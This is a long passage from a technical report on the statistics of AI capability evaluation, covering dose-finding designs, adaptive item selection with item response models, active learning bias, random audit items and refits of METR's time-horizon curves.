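Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, prove that the problem extends beyond one working curve. If toxicity is known only to rise with dose, no design can guarantee that every patient from some point on will receive the best dose. A trial that always gives the next patient the dose currently estimated to be best is therefore not guaranteed to find the best dose, however many patients it enrols.

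The proof compares two drugs that differ in toxicity only at the third dose. The second dose is best for one drug, and the third is best for the other. Suppose a design always settles on the second dose when that dose is best. It does so after a finite series of results, and the same series has a positive probability of occurring with the other drug. From then on the trial uses only the second dose, where the drugs behave identically, so it can never correct the mistake.

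This does not contradict Shen and O'Quigley, who consider only true curves that are close enough to the working curve. A similar argument applies even when the curve's shape is known but two or more of its parameters are not, such as the threshold and slope of a logistic model. Results at one dose cannot determine all of them.

The remedy is to keep using two doses, one just below the target and one just above. Azriel and colleagues adapt a design that Mukerjee published in 1981, in which patients enter in pairs and each patient in a pair gets one of the two doses. The design estimates toxicity by isotonic regression, which requires only that the estimates never fall as the dose rises. Azriel and colleagues prove that it settles on the correct pair of doses and identifies the better of the two.

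They also offer a version that treats fewer patients at the second-best dose. The k-th time the same pair comes up, the patient gets the apparently worse dose with probability 1/k. If the pair never changes, about five of the first 100 patients and about ten of the first 10,000 get that dose. The share shrinks towards zero, but some patients always continue to get it, which is enough to correct a mistake eventually.

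"Eventually" may be a long time, so Azriel and colleagues also simulated 10,000 trials in each of several settings. The table gives results after 50 patients, which is about as large as such trials usually get. Over the six doses, toxicity rises from 10% to 30% on the shallow curve and from 7% to 98% on the steep one.

| Curve and target | Right dose found, continual reassessment | Right dose found, Mukerjee's pairs | Patients at right dose, continual reassessment | Patients at right dose, Mukerjee's pairs |
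|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 20% | 26.9% | 34.1% | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| Shallow, 22% | 26.3% | 32.5% | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| Steep, 20% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| Steep, 30% | 65.2% | 63.5% | 51.2% | 37.1% |

On the steep curve, continual reassessment gave more patients the right dose and found it about as often. On the shallow curve, it did worse at both. So the theorem does not make the method a bad choice for a small trial, but the method's performance depends heavily on a curve that the trial can hardly check. Every design had difficulty with the shallow curve, and AI evaluators may face the same difficulty because the success curves of recent systems are also shallow.

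### Where AI evaluations differ

Concentrating runs on either side of the threshold can protect the estimate of that threshold, which is often all that dose finders need. An evaluator who also reports an 80% threshold needs data from parts of the curve that this design leaves untested. Evaluators also lack the dose finders' ethical reason for concentrating runs, because a failed run in a properly contained evaluation harms nobody. They can put runs where they expect easy successes or certain failures, and the only objection is the cost.

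AI tasks are also not interchangeable the way stimuli are. A psychophysicist can show the same pattern 50 times and get 50 nearly independent answers. If a staircase for an AI system kept returning to the same few four-hour tasks, the level it settled on would reflect the quirks of those tasks. Using a new task for every run avoids this but soon exhausts a suite with few long tasks. Adaptive testing on AI benchmarks is easier because it can draw on thousands of existing questions.

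The most serious difference is that hard enough tasks may not exist. An experimenter can always dim a light until nobody sees it, but an evaluator cannot produce a reliable 100-hour task on demand. The two-dose remedy fails if no level lies beyond the target. When even the highest dose is less toxic than the target, Mukerjee's design eventually gives every patient that dose. An evaluator who followed the same rule with a very capable system would eventually run only the longest tasks, and the estimated threshold would depend on an assumed slope.

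A task suite also has to serve more than one system. Tasks near the threshold of today's leading system will be easy for a later one, so evaluators who keep running them can look for a reliability ceiling in the later system without building new tasks.

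## Experiments with adaptive item selection on AI benchmarks

Evaluators can run adaptive tests on public benchmarks by estimating each question's difficulty from older systems' answers. Recent experiments show that this greatly reduces the number of questions needed. They offer much less evidence on whether an evaluator would notice that a measurement model fitted to older systems is wrong for a new system.

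### How an adaptive test runs

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school testing. Their version, Fluid Benchmarking, goes like this:

1. Collect the passes and failures of many earlier models on a benchmark and fit a two-parameter item response model to them. This gives every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a.
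2. Freeze those values and give the new model a starting ability estimate θ.
3. For every unused item, compute the Fisher information a²p(1 − p), where p = σ(a(θ − b)), and pick the item with the most.
4. Run the model on that item and update θ to the value that is most probable given the answers so far and a prior distribution.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error of θ falls below a chosen limit.

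Because of the factor a², an item with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information at 50% success. The loop therefore tends to select items that separated strong from weak models in the past.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate item response model for each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six other models. To check the estimates, they used each checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability. They also measured how much a model's score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

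| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation between checkpoints | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

More than half of the improvement in ranking at 10 items comes from the item response model, which helps even when items are chosen at random. Choosing items adaptively mainly makes the scores steadier. Reaching a given standard error took about 20 items early in one training run and more than 80 midway, so a fixed test length would have been wasteful.

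The method also selects fewer faulty questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. A wrong answer key tends to give a question low discrimination, which keeps it out of the test. But the same filter removes sound questions that did not separate the older models, even if they would show something new about a later one.

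### Why a wrong model is hard to see from inside the loop

If all items have the same discrimination, the loop keeps choosing items that the system should pass about half the time. As in a staircase procedure, the observed pass rate then settles near one half even if the assumed success curve has the wrong shape, so an evaluator who compares the predicted and observed pass rates will find no gap. The standard error also shrinks as expected, because the evaluator calculates it from the assumed curve.

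Hofmann and colleagues' measures might not expose the fault either. Ranks stay the same if every ability estimate is off by the same amount, and a wrong curve can produce steady scores. Their rank comparison is still a useful check, because the ability estimates have to predict plain accuracy on the second benchmark, which is calculated without the item response model. However, the 102 older models and the six test models were all language models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the experiment did not try the method on a different kind of system.

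They also point out that items no older model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new system stronger than all the older ones soon reaches those items, and the test can no longer rank them by difficulty. They recommend refitting the item response model regularly with fresh results, but those results do not exist yet for the most capable system of the day.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, where a pass means a safe response. They repeatedly set aside 10 models at random and fitted the item response model to the rest. On every benchmark where adaptive testing reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results, it needed at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed 99.9% fewer, or about six of the 5,694 prompts.

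They also compared the item response model's average prediction for each item with the observed average, and the typical error was at most four percentage points. This tests the model's fit, but it averages over all the AI models, so one unusual system's answers could differ greatly from the predictions without changing the result much.

For a safety claim, the top of the scale needs the most care. On a benchmark called Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this range as extra resolution among the safest models. On 1,000 prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% amount to 43 unsafe responses and one, but the logistic curve can place the two models nearly five units apart in ability. A reliability ceiling would distort this part of the curve.

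### Predicting results on tasks the system has not tried

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues ran a harder test in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (April 2026). They collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. In each of 20 rounds, they fitted their measurement model to the answers of 55 randomly chosen language models and treated the other 10 as new. They then used each new model's answers to a few items from 16 tasks to predict its scores on 112 other tasks.

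Their measurement model allows more than one ability:

p = σ(α(g + k·θ − δ))

Here g is a general ability that affects every item, θ is a short list of further abilities, and k is how much the item draws on each of them. α is the item's discrimination and δ is its difficulty. The main version has three abilities, including the general one. In the data, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variation between models.

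When a test measures several abilities, the best item depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Krumdick and colleagues use V-optimality, which selects the item whose answer would most reduce the average variance of predictions for the target tasks. This favours items that draw on abilities many of the target tasks share.

After 16 items, the average error was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 it was below 6. Some of that error is noise in the scores. Each task's score came from 128 items, so even exactly correct probabilities could differ from it by up to about 3.5 points on average.

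The baselines included plain task averages, a separate regression for every task, and a one-dimensional item response model that selects items by Fisher information. When all items were chosen in advance, the one-dimensional model did about as well as the larger model up to 32 items, and regression did better than both at 1,024. The larger model had a clearer lead when items were chosen one at a time. The two item response models were almost equal on the easier problem of predicting new items from a single familiar task, with errors of 5.4 and 5.5 points after 16 items.

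Items also differ greatly in cost. A question about faulty tables costs about 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's expected benefit by the average number of tokens that the older models had used on it. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items regardless of their expected benefit did much worse.

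Adjusting for cost changed what the test covered. Without the adjustment, the program often chose intermediate algebra and a demanding reading benchmark, but both dropped out of the most frequently used tasks when it was applied, and short general-knowledge questions appeared more often. If long tasks depend on an ability that short questions don't measure, a cost-aware rule will tend to discard the items that could show this. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that their data consist mainly of short tasks and may not represent long ones.

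Their experiment could have exposed a badly wrong measurement model because they compared predictions with actual results. Someone who uses the method and stops after 16 items has no such comparison. With so few answers, the estimate also relies on a prior built from the older models' abilities, which pulls the estimate for an unusual system towards the pattern of those models. The 112 tasks were "held-out" only in the sense that the new models' answers were hidden, since the researchers had already estimated the tasks' difficulties from the other 55 models.

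### Active learning over generated capabilities

An evaluator can also choose which capability to test next instead of which question. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and write 8,529 tasks for them. They turned each capability's description into a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar descriptions close together. They then used a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes nearby points have similar scores, to predict a system's score at every point on the map.

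One selection rule tests the capability whose score is most uncertain, and another tests the capability expected to reduce average uncertainty the most. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3-mini, half of the 78 capabilities were candidates for testing and the other half were used to check the predictions. Testing started with two random capabilities. Prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but uncertainty fell faster under the second.

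Only the prediction error is evidence about the model. If the settings of a Gaussian process are fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the tested points lie and not on their scores, so it would fall just as quickly if nearby capabilities had unrelated scores. The prediction error on the 39 reserved capabilities could reveal that nearby scores are unrelated on average. It would be much less likely to reveal a single weakness surrounded by strengths, because the smoothness assumption spreads a sharp local dip across its neighbours. The check also covers only capabilities that o4-mini generated, and a manual review found that many of the tasks within a capability were similar.

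### When the new system is better than the old ones

Random splits are an easy test of generalisation because the "new" models come from the same population as the old ones. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the strongest of the 65 models would land in the test group in only about three of the 20 rounds, and its errors would then be averaged with those of nine others. They separately checked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model outside their dataset, and found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned before answering. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one system and eight held-out tasks.

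*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) includes a test closer to real use, in which methods learn from weaker models and estimate the scores of stronger ones. On seven datasets, the methods learned from models in the bottom 50% or 70% and then estimated the scores of the top 30% from a tenth of the questions. A simple average over a random sample of questions beat every method that used patterns in the answers of the models they learned from, except augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). AIPW also makes predictions, but corrects them using its errors on the sampled questions.

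With ordinary random splits the order reversed, and random sampling and AIPW did significantly worse than the other methods. So the usual held-out experiment can favour methods that fail on a stronger system. A developer who wants to show that its new system is below a dangerous level is testing a stronger system, and should give little weight to accuracy measured on random splits.

### Active learning bias

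Adaptive selection can hide a wrong curve. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can also make predictions worse than those from randomly chosen data. Active learning bias is the amount by which prediction error exceeds the lowest error the assumed model could achieve over all the cases the researcher wants to predict.

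The mechanism is the trade-off between variance and bias that Box and Draper described. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the researcher fits a straight line. Measuring only at the two ends minimises variance but gives y = x, which is too high everywhere in between. Measuring evenly over the range gives y = x − 1/6. That line is also wrong, but its errors balance over the range, and its average squared error is 1/180 instead of 1/30.

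Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 trials each, in which the true curve was quadratic. When the assumed curve was quadratic or cubic, adaptive selection reached the best possible predictions sooner than random selection. When the assumed curve was a straight line, adaptive selection ended up with worse predictions than random selection. In the workshop version of the paper, they report a correlation of 0.95 between the size of the bias from adaptive selection and the misspecification, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line.

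For linear models like these, the best next measurement doesn't depend on earlier results, so the bias must come from an unrepresentative sample rather than from following a mistaken estimate. A second simulation is closer to an AI evaluation, because the outcomes are binary and each answer affects which question is asked next. Simulated people accepted or refused gambles from a set of 200. The researchers assumed that these people followed expected utility theory, but generated their choices from cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better. Adaptive selection again gave worse predictions than random selection, though the link with the degree of misspecification was weaker. When the choices followed expected utility theory, the bias disappeared.

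One proposed remedy is to assume the data are noisier than they are. In the quadratic example, assuming ten times the true standard deviation removed the measured bias, even when the placement of trials stayed the same. However, the error measure penalises confident mistakes, so a less confident prediction scores better even if the fitted line is no closer to the truth. An evaluator who assumed noisier data would probably report a wider interval around a threshold that was still wrong.

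Adaptive selection is safe if the measurement model is right, and Sloman and colleagues cite theory suggesting that it tolerates slight errors in the model. It can also be safe when the claim concerns only the region being sampled, as in dose finding. In other cases, they recommend testing for misspecification, using more flexible models, or including exploratory trials.

### What a random share costs

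The simplest exploratory trials are items drawn at random from the whole pool. An evaluator might choose 80% of the items adaptively and draw the other 20% at random as an audit. Suppose all items in the pool have the same discrimination, and their difficulties are spread evenly from four logits below the system's estimated ability to four above. If all 100 items in a test are chosen adaptively, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 logits. With 20 of the 100 drawn at random, it rises to 0.21 if the audit items count towards the estimate and 0.22 if they don't. This makes the interval around the estimate 6% to 12% wider, and restoring the original precision would take 12% to 25% more items.

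That takes little extra testing, but a small audit detects little. In the table, the evaluator fits the curve to the adaptive items alone and then predicts the audit results. The third column gives the gap between observed and predicted average success that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. The last column is for a system with a 90% reliability ceiling and uses only the easiest quarter of the audit items.

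| Total items | Audit items | Detectable gap in average success | Chance of detecting a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 23 points | about 15% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 7 points | about 70% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2 points | nearly 100% |

The ceiling lowers the overall average by less than three points, so the evaluator has to look at the easy items separately. The fitted curve is too high for easy items but slightly too low for some hard ones, and these errors partly cancel. An evaluator who is mainly concerned about a ceiling should draw more of the audit items from the easy end. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods for building fixed test sets ensures coverage by taking items in turn from each quarter of the difficulty range.

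The table also shows that auditing conflicts with the shorter tests described above. A fifth of a 16-item test is about three items, which is too few for an audit. An evaluator who uses adaptive selection to shrink the test that far needs a separate set of items for the audit, and that set will be much larger than the test.

Random draws can correct an estimate as well as check it. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a way to measure a model's error with fewer labelled examples. The program draws each item with a known probability and weights the result by the inverse of that probability, so an item that is four times as likely to be drawn counts a quarter as much. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool, whether or not the measurement model is right, as long as every item has some chance of being drawn. Fluid Benchmarking always takes the most informative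 item, so weighting cannot correct its estimate. If each draw instead had a 20% chance of coming from the whole pool, no result would need a weight above five.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds cheap predictions to this scheme. Using predictions in place of the missing results generally gives a biased answer, so the method uses them only as a baseline and estimates the remaining error from the weighted sample. In its simplest form, with random audit items, the calculation is

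corrected average = average prediction over the pool + average of (observed − predicted) over the audit items

For the 100-item test, the standard error of this corrected average is 7.8 percentage points. The item response model alone would give 2.7 points if it were right. Drawing all 100 items at random and taking the plain average would give 5.0 points, and adding the same correction would reduce that to 3.5. A 20% share is therefore a poor basis for correcting the average and makes more sense as a warning that the model is wrong. An evaluator who needs an average that doesn't depend on the curve does better to draw every item at random, or with probabilities chosen for that purpose. In this pool, the best such probabilities would reduce the standard error only from 3.5 points to about 3.3.

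Random draws also affect how developers prepare. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proves that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee that a developer will work on what lies outside it. A developer who cannot predict the draw does best by improving on every task that might come up. This advantage of random draws fades as the evaluator reveals more tasks. After t rounds with k tasks each, from a pool of N, the paper's bound on the resulting loss is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 200 tasks per round and a pool of 1,000, the bound reaches half its maximum after five rounds. An evaluator who publishes the drawn tasks therefore has to keep adding new ones, including kinds of task that the old pool did not cover.

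## Reanalyses of published time horizon measurements

METR publishes the raw results behind its time horizons, so anyone can fit a different curve to the same passes and failures. Both METR staff and outside statisticians have done so, mostly using Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR introduced in January 2026. Their refits agree more closely on how fast AI systems have improved than on the time horizon of any one strong system.

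### Where Time Horizon 1.1 puts its tasks

The suite has 228 tasks, from about one second to about 30 hours long. According to METR's March 2026 note, 66 are very short tasks, 157 come from HCAST (a collection of mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems), and five come from RE-Bench (machine-learning optimisation problems). A person needs eight hours or more for 31 of the tasks, but METR measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

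METR did not calculate its allocation of tasks to serve a particular aim. In its January announcement, it said it had added 73 tasks that passed its quality checks, removed 15 and revised 53, without a rigid rule for choosing them. Scores changed partly because of these revisions and partly because of random variation between runs. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the old and new suites measure slightly different thresholds.

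For a strong system, most tasks in the suite are too easy to provide much information about the 50% threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a threshold of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so the logistic model gives it a 98% chance of passing a one-minute task. If all 66 very short tasks took a minute, together they would provide about as much information about the threshold as five 12-hour tasks. The very short tasks are much more useful for detecting a reliability ceiling.

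Repeated runs on a task add less information than the same number of independent runs would. The March note gives eight runs per task as typical, and METR's results page describes six. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks and failed every run on another third. If runs were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, all six runs on a task would have the same result about 3% of the time. Six matching results on two thirds of the tasks implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between runs, so six runs on one task provide about as much information as 1.3 independent runs.

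In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems. A system's runs on a given task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a logistic curve that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

### How 14 tasks could support a threshold

A LessWrong post counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's first suite, which raised a fair question about thresholds in that range. METR staff replied that the trend holds when they fit other curves. That answers a doubt about the rate of progress, but it doesn't show how well the suite measured any single system's time horizon.

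If the estimate used only the 14 tasks, and they were independent and all at the threshold, with the slope known to be 1, the 95% interval would extend by a factor of 2.9 in each direction. METR's interval for GPT-5 on that suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes, or about a factor of two in each direction. The extra precision comes from shorter and longer tasks, which affect the estimate at the threshold only through the assumed curve. A nonparametric estimate follows local success rates without assuming a formula, so it cannot use distant tasks in this way and its interval is wider.

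The wider interval discards useful information if the logistic model is right. It is the better choice if the model is doubtful, because the narrow interval then implies more precision than the tasks near the threshold support.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting procedure. The program was meant to find the threshold and slope with the highest likelihood. It had instead been maximising

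C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to keep estimates from small samples from becoming extreme. Here it pulled every slope β towards zero, and METR had no good reason to expect slopes near zero. The corrected program sets C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

Flattening the curve raises a strong system's 50% threshold, as with the easy-only suite in the worked comparison. It lowers a weak system's 50% threshold because that system fails most of the suite. The correction lowered recent systems' 50% thresholds by up to 20%, had a smaller effect on those of earlier systems, and generally raised 80% thresholds.

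The mistake was in the software, not the logistic model, but it affected threshold estimates as a wrong slope would. The same penalty would have distorted the estimates less if there had been enough tasks beyond the strong systems' thresholds.

### Other curves for Claude Opus 4.6

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. The March note focuses on Opus 4.6, whose 50% threshold was the highest at the time and therefore the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

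In one check, METR replaced every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes with a success and refitted the same logistic model. The 50% threshold fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The 80% threshold nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the fitted slope rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.9. The same change caused no large drop in the 50% threshold for the other systems.

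Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve here, as they did in the worked comparison, because a failure on a task where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%.

METR tried eleven alternatives, which deal with easy failures in several ways:

- One version gives all AI systems the same slope, so a few failures by one system can hardly change it.
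- Another multiplies the success rate by 0.995, a reliability ceiling that METR took from research on human errors in trivial tasks. A variant also allows for some correlation between runs on the same task.
- The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly. If it agrees with a logistic curve at 50% and 80%, it predicts about 5% failures where the logistic predicts 0.1%.
- Fitting by squared error makes a failure at 99.9% only four times as costly as one at 50%.
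- The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failed task as a death.
- Four methods are nonparametric, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

Across these methods, the 50% threshold for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% threshold by a factor of about two. The table gives results for four of the methods. METR reports the last three results after correcting for noise in task lengths. The table shows them without that correction, which was removed using the size METR reports for it.

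| Curve | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each system | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 hours | about 77 minutes |
| Weibull | about 11.2 hours | about 68 minutes |
| Logistic, one slope for all systems | about 8.4 hours | about 96 minutes |

The ceiling changes little here, but METR fixed it at 99.5% rather than estimating it. If Opus 4.6 fails one easy task in 20, the version with that ceiling is also wrong, and the ceiling's small effect doesn't show how much a lower one would change the results.

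METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and its interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, supports this. If the suite kept the same task lengths, METR would need about 40 times as many tasks to make sampling error as small as the spread between these curves. Nobody can build that many, but a few dozen tasks at well-chosen lengths would help both to reduce sampling error and to test the curve. Testing the curve is therefore worthwhile even though the choice of curve is not currently the main source of error.

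### What held-out families can show

METR also compared the alternatives by cross-validation. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the system's remaining results, and predicted the results on the missing family. Leaving out whole families keeps near-duplicates of the held-out tasks out of the fitting data, where they would make the held-out results easier to predict.

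The logistic model with one slope for all systems predicted best by squared error and log-likelihood. The Weibull curve, most of the other logistic versions and one nonparametric method came next, with similar scores. METR also tried pulling each system's slope towards the average slope, and predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. Regularisation would therefore have helped if it had pulled slopes towards the average instead of zero.

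Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with more measures. They divided the 79 families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored every curve on 12 measures. Some of these score the threshold directly. For a 50% threshold, each failure on a shorter task and each success on a longer one adds a penalty of 0.5. For an 80% threshold, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. The shared slope scored better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12.

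This is good evidence for using the shared slope to predict results on new tasks like those in the suite, but weaker evidence that all systems have the same slope. A shared slope can predict better even when the true slopes differ, as long as the differences are smaller than the error in estimating each slope separately.

Nor does it show that the curve is right for longer tasks, because the held-out families come from the same range of lengths as the rest. The Weibull curve shows how little cross-validation may reveal about the region beyond 30 hours. With a 50% threshold of h, it can be written as

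p = exp(−log 2 × (t/h)^k)

In a simple model of long tasks, a system has a constant chance of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of work and never recovers from one. This gives k = 1 and an 80% threshold that is 32% of the 50% threshold. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 10%, which requires k to be about 0.49 and the risk per hour to fall as tasks get longer. Mixing tasks with different error rates could cause this, because most runs on tasks with high error rates fail early and the runs that survive longer are mainly on tasks with lower error rates.

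The next table compares that Weibull curve with a logistic curve that has the same 50% and 80% thresholds.

| Task length | 1 minute | 1 hour | 4 hours | 30 hours | 120 hours | 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 98% | 82% | 66% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Weibull | 97% | 81% | 67% | 34% | 12% | 0.1% |

The curves differ by at most three percentage points up to 30 hours. If both curves were fixed in advance, an evaluator would need about 2,200 independent 30-hour tasks to tell them apart with 80% power. About 160 independent 120-hour tasks would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone has.

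The difference between the two curves could matter for safety. For a dangerous project that would take a person 1,200 hours, one curve predicts that the system has a real chance of success, while the other predicts almost none.

### A bend between two and 30 minutes

Inside the suite's range, Nguyen and Fithian did find a fault in the logistic model. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, fitted to the data:

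log(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β·f(log t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j, and all systems share β and f. Nguyen and Fithian built f as a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. METR had tried a separate spline for each system, and these did no better than the logistic model with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were separate, since one system has too few results to determine the shape of a flexible curve. The results of 26 systems on the same tasks provide much more evidence about that shape.

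A second version allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, similarities between tasks in the same family, and correlation between runs. Both versions had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic model on all 12 measures of how well they predicted held-out results.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so on average a 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a three-minute task. By this measure, raising the threshold from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both appear as tenfold improvements on METR's chart.

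Much of the improvement in prediction came from systems with thresholds of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate lies outside METR's original 95% interval, which accounted for different tasks but not for a different curve. This is an example, in real data, of the error described at the start of the report.

Several of the allocations in the worked comparison could not have detected the bend, because they had no tasks in the middle of the curve. The bend showed up in METR's suite because the suite had tasks at many lengths, including some that are not ideal for locating any single threshold. Tasks that are uninformative about today's strongest system were near the thresholds of earlier systems, so pooling the systems made it possible to test the curve with those tasks.

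The meaning of the bend is less certain. It could reflect how AI systems cope with tasks of different lengths, but errors in the human times or differences between METR's collections of tasks could also produce it. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a jump in success at one minute, where one collection ends and another begins. A new set of 2-to-30-minute tasks, built differently, would help distinguish these explanations.

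Nguyen and Fithian also found that, after rescaling, the abilities αⱼ from their second version are almost identical to the time horizons from the shared-slope logistic model. METR's original chart may therefore track capability quite well even where its scale in minutes is wrong. This could be enough for comparing systems, but not for a safety case.

They warn that there could be more flat or steep stretches among longer tasks, and argue that their plot of human time against estimated difficulty would show them, while checks on a straight-line model would not. But if every system fails a task, or every system passes it, the results set only a limit on its difficulty, and the plotted difficulty depends mostly on what the model already assumes about tasks of that length.

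### Trends are more stable than thresholds

Most public discussion of time horizons concerns the doubling time, which is how long the best systems' threshold takes to double. The doubling time is less sensitive to the curve than the thresholds are, because an error that multiplies every threshold by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reports a similar result for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the thresholds were less stable. This supports METR staff's reply to the critique of the 14 tasks, though that reply is limited.

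Errors that grow with capability are harder to dismiss because they bend the most recent part of the trend. Using the shared slope for Opus 4.6 instead of its own lowers its threshold from 12 to about 8.4 hours. That drop is half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2023.

The choice of period makes a larger difference to a forecast. METR's January update gave a doubling time of 197 days for the trend since 2019 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. A 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 43 hours after a year at the slower rate and about 210 hours at the faster one.

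A trend line is a second assumed curve, fitted over release dates instead of task lengths. In a Bayesian refit of METR's data, four models of the trend fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. Testing existing systems on more tasks would make their time horizon estimates more precise, but only results from later systems can show which trend continues. METR's six-month extrapolation in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore depended on assumptions about both task difficulty and progress over time.

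### Why an 80% threshold depends more on the curve

Some evaluators prefer a higher success rate than 50% because it is closer to what a user would call reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, uses an 80% target for its time horizon on cyber tasks. The METR refits suggest that a wrong curve can cause a larger error at 80% than at 50%. Changing the curve moved the 80% time horizon for Opus 4.6 by a factor of two and the 50% time horizon by a factor of 1.5.

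The slope explains most of this, because it enters the formula for the 80% threshold directly but drops out at 50%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides an example from outside METR's suite, estimating how often the company's coding agents completed internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

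If only the two October figures were available, and each group were placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the logistic curve through them would have a slope of about 0.66. It would cross 50% at about 2.2 hours, which is within the range of the data. It would cross 80% at about 16 minutes, less than a seventh of the length of the shortest task in either group, so the 80% estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed logistic form.

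The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% threshold on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so its agreement with the two-point calculation does not confirm either figure. Estimates in the style of METR's chart, which he derives from a general capability index and its past relation to METR's thresholds, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These ratios therefore combine a real difference between kinds of work with errors in the curve, the index and the adjustment.

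An 80% threshold depends more on the curve in theory, but it can be easier to verify than a 50% threshold when the suite has too few hard tasks. Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an 80% threshold of about four hours. METR has tasks both shorter and longer than that, so an evaluator could check the success rate there directly. The model's 50% threshold was so close to the upper end of the suite that METR warned, when it added the model to the chart in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

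### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR extended the range on 20 November 2026 with a new task suite called TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update. Newsroom America reports that TH2 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

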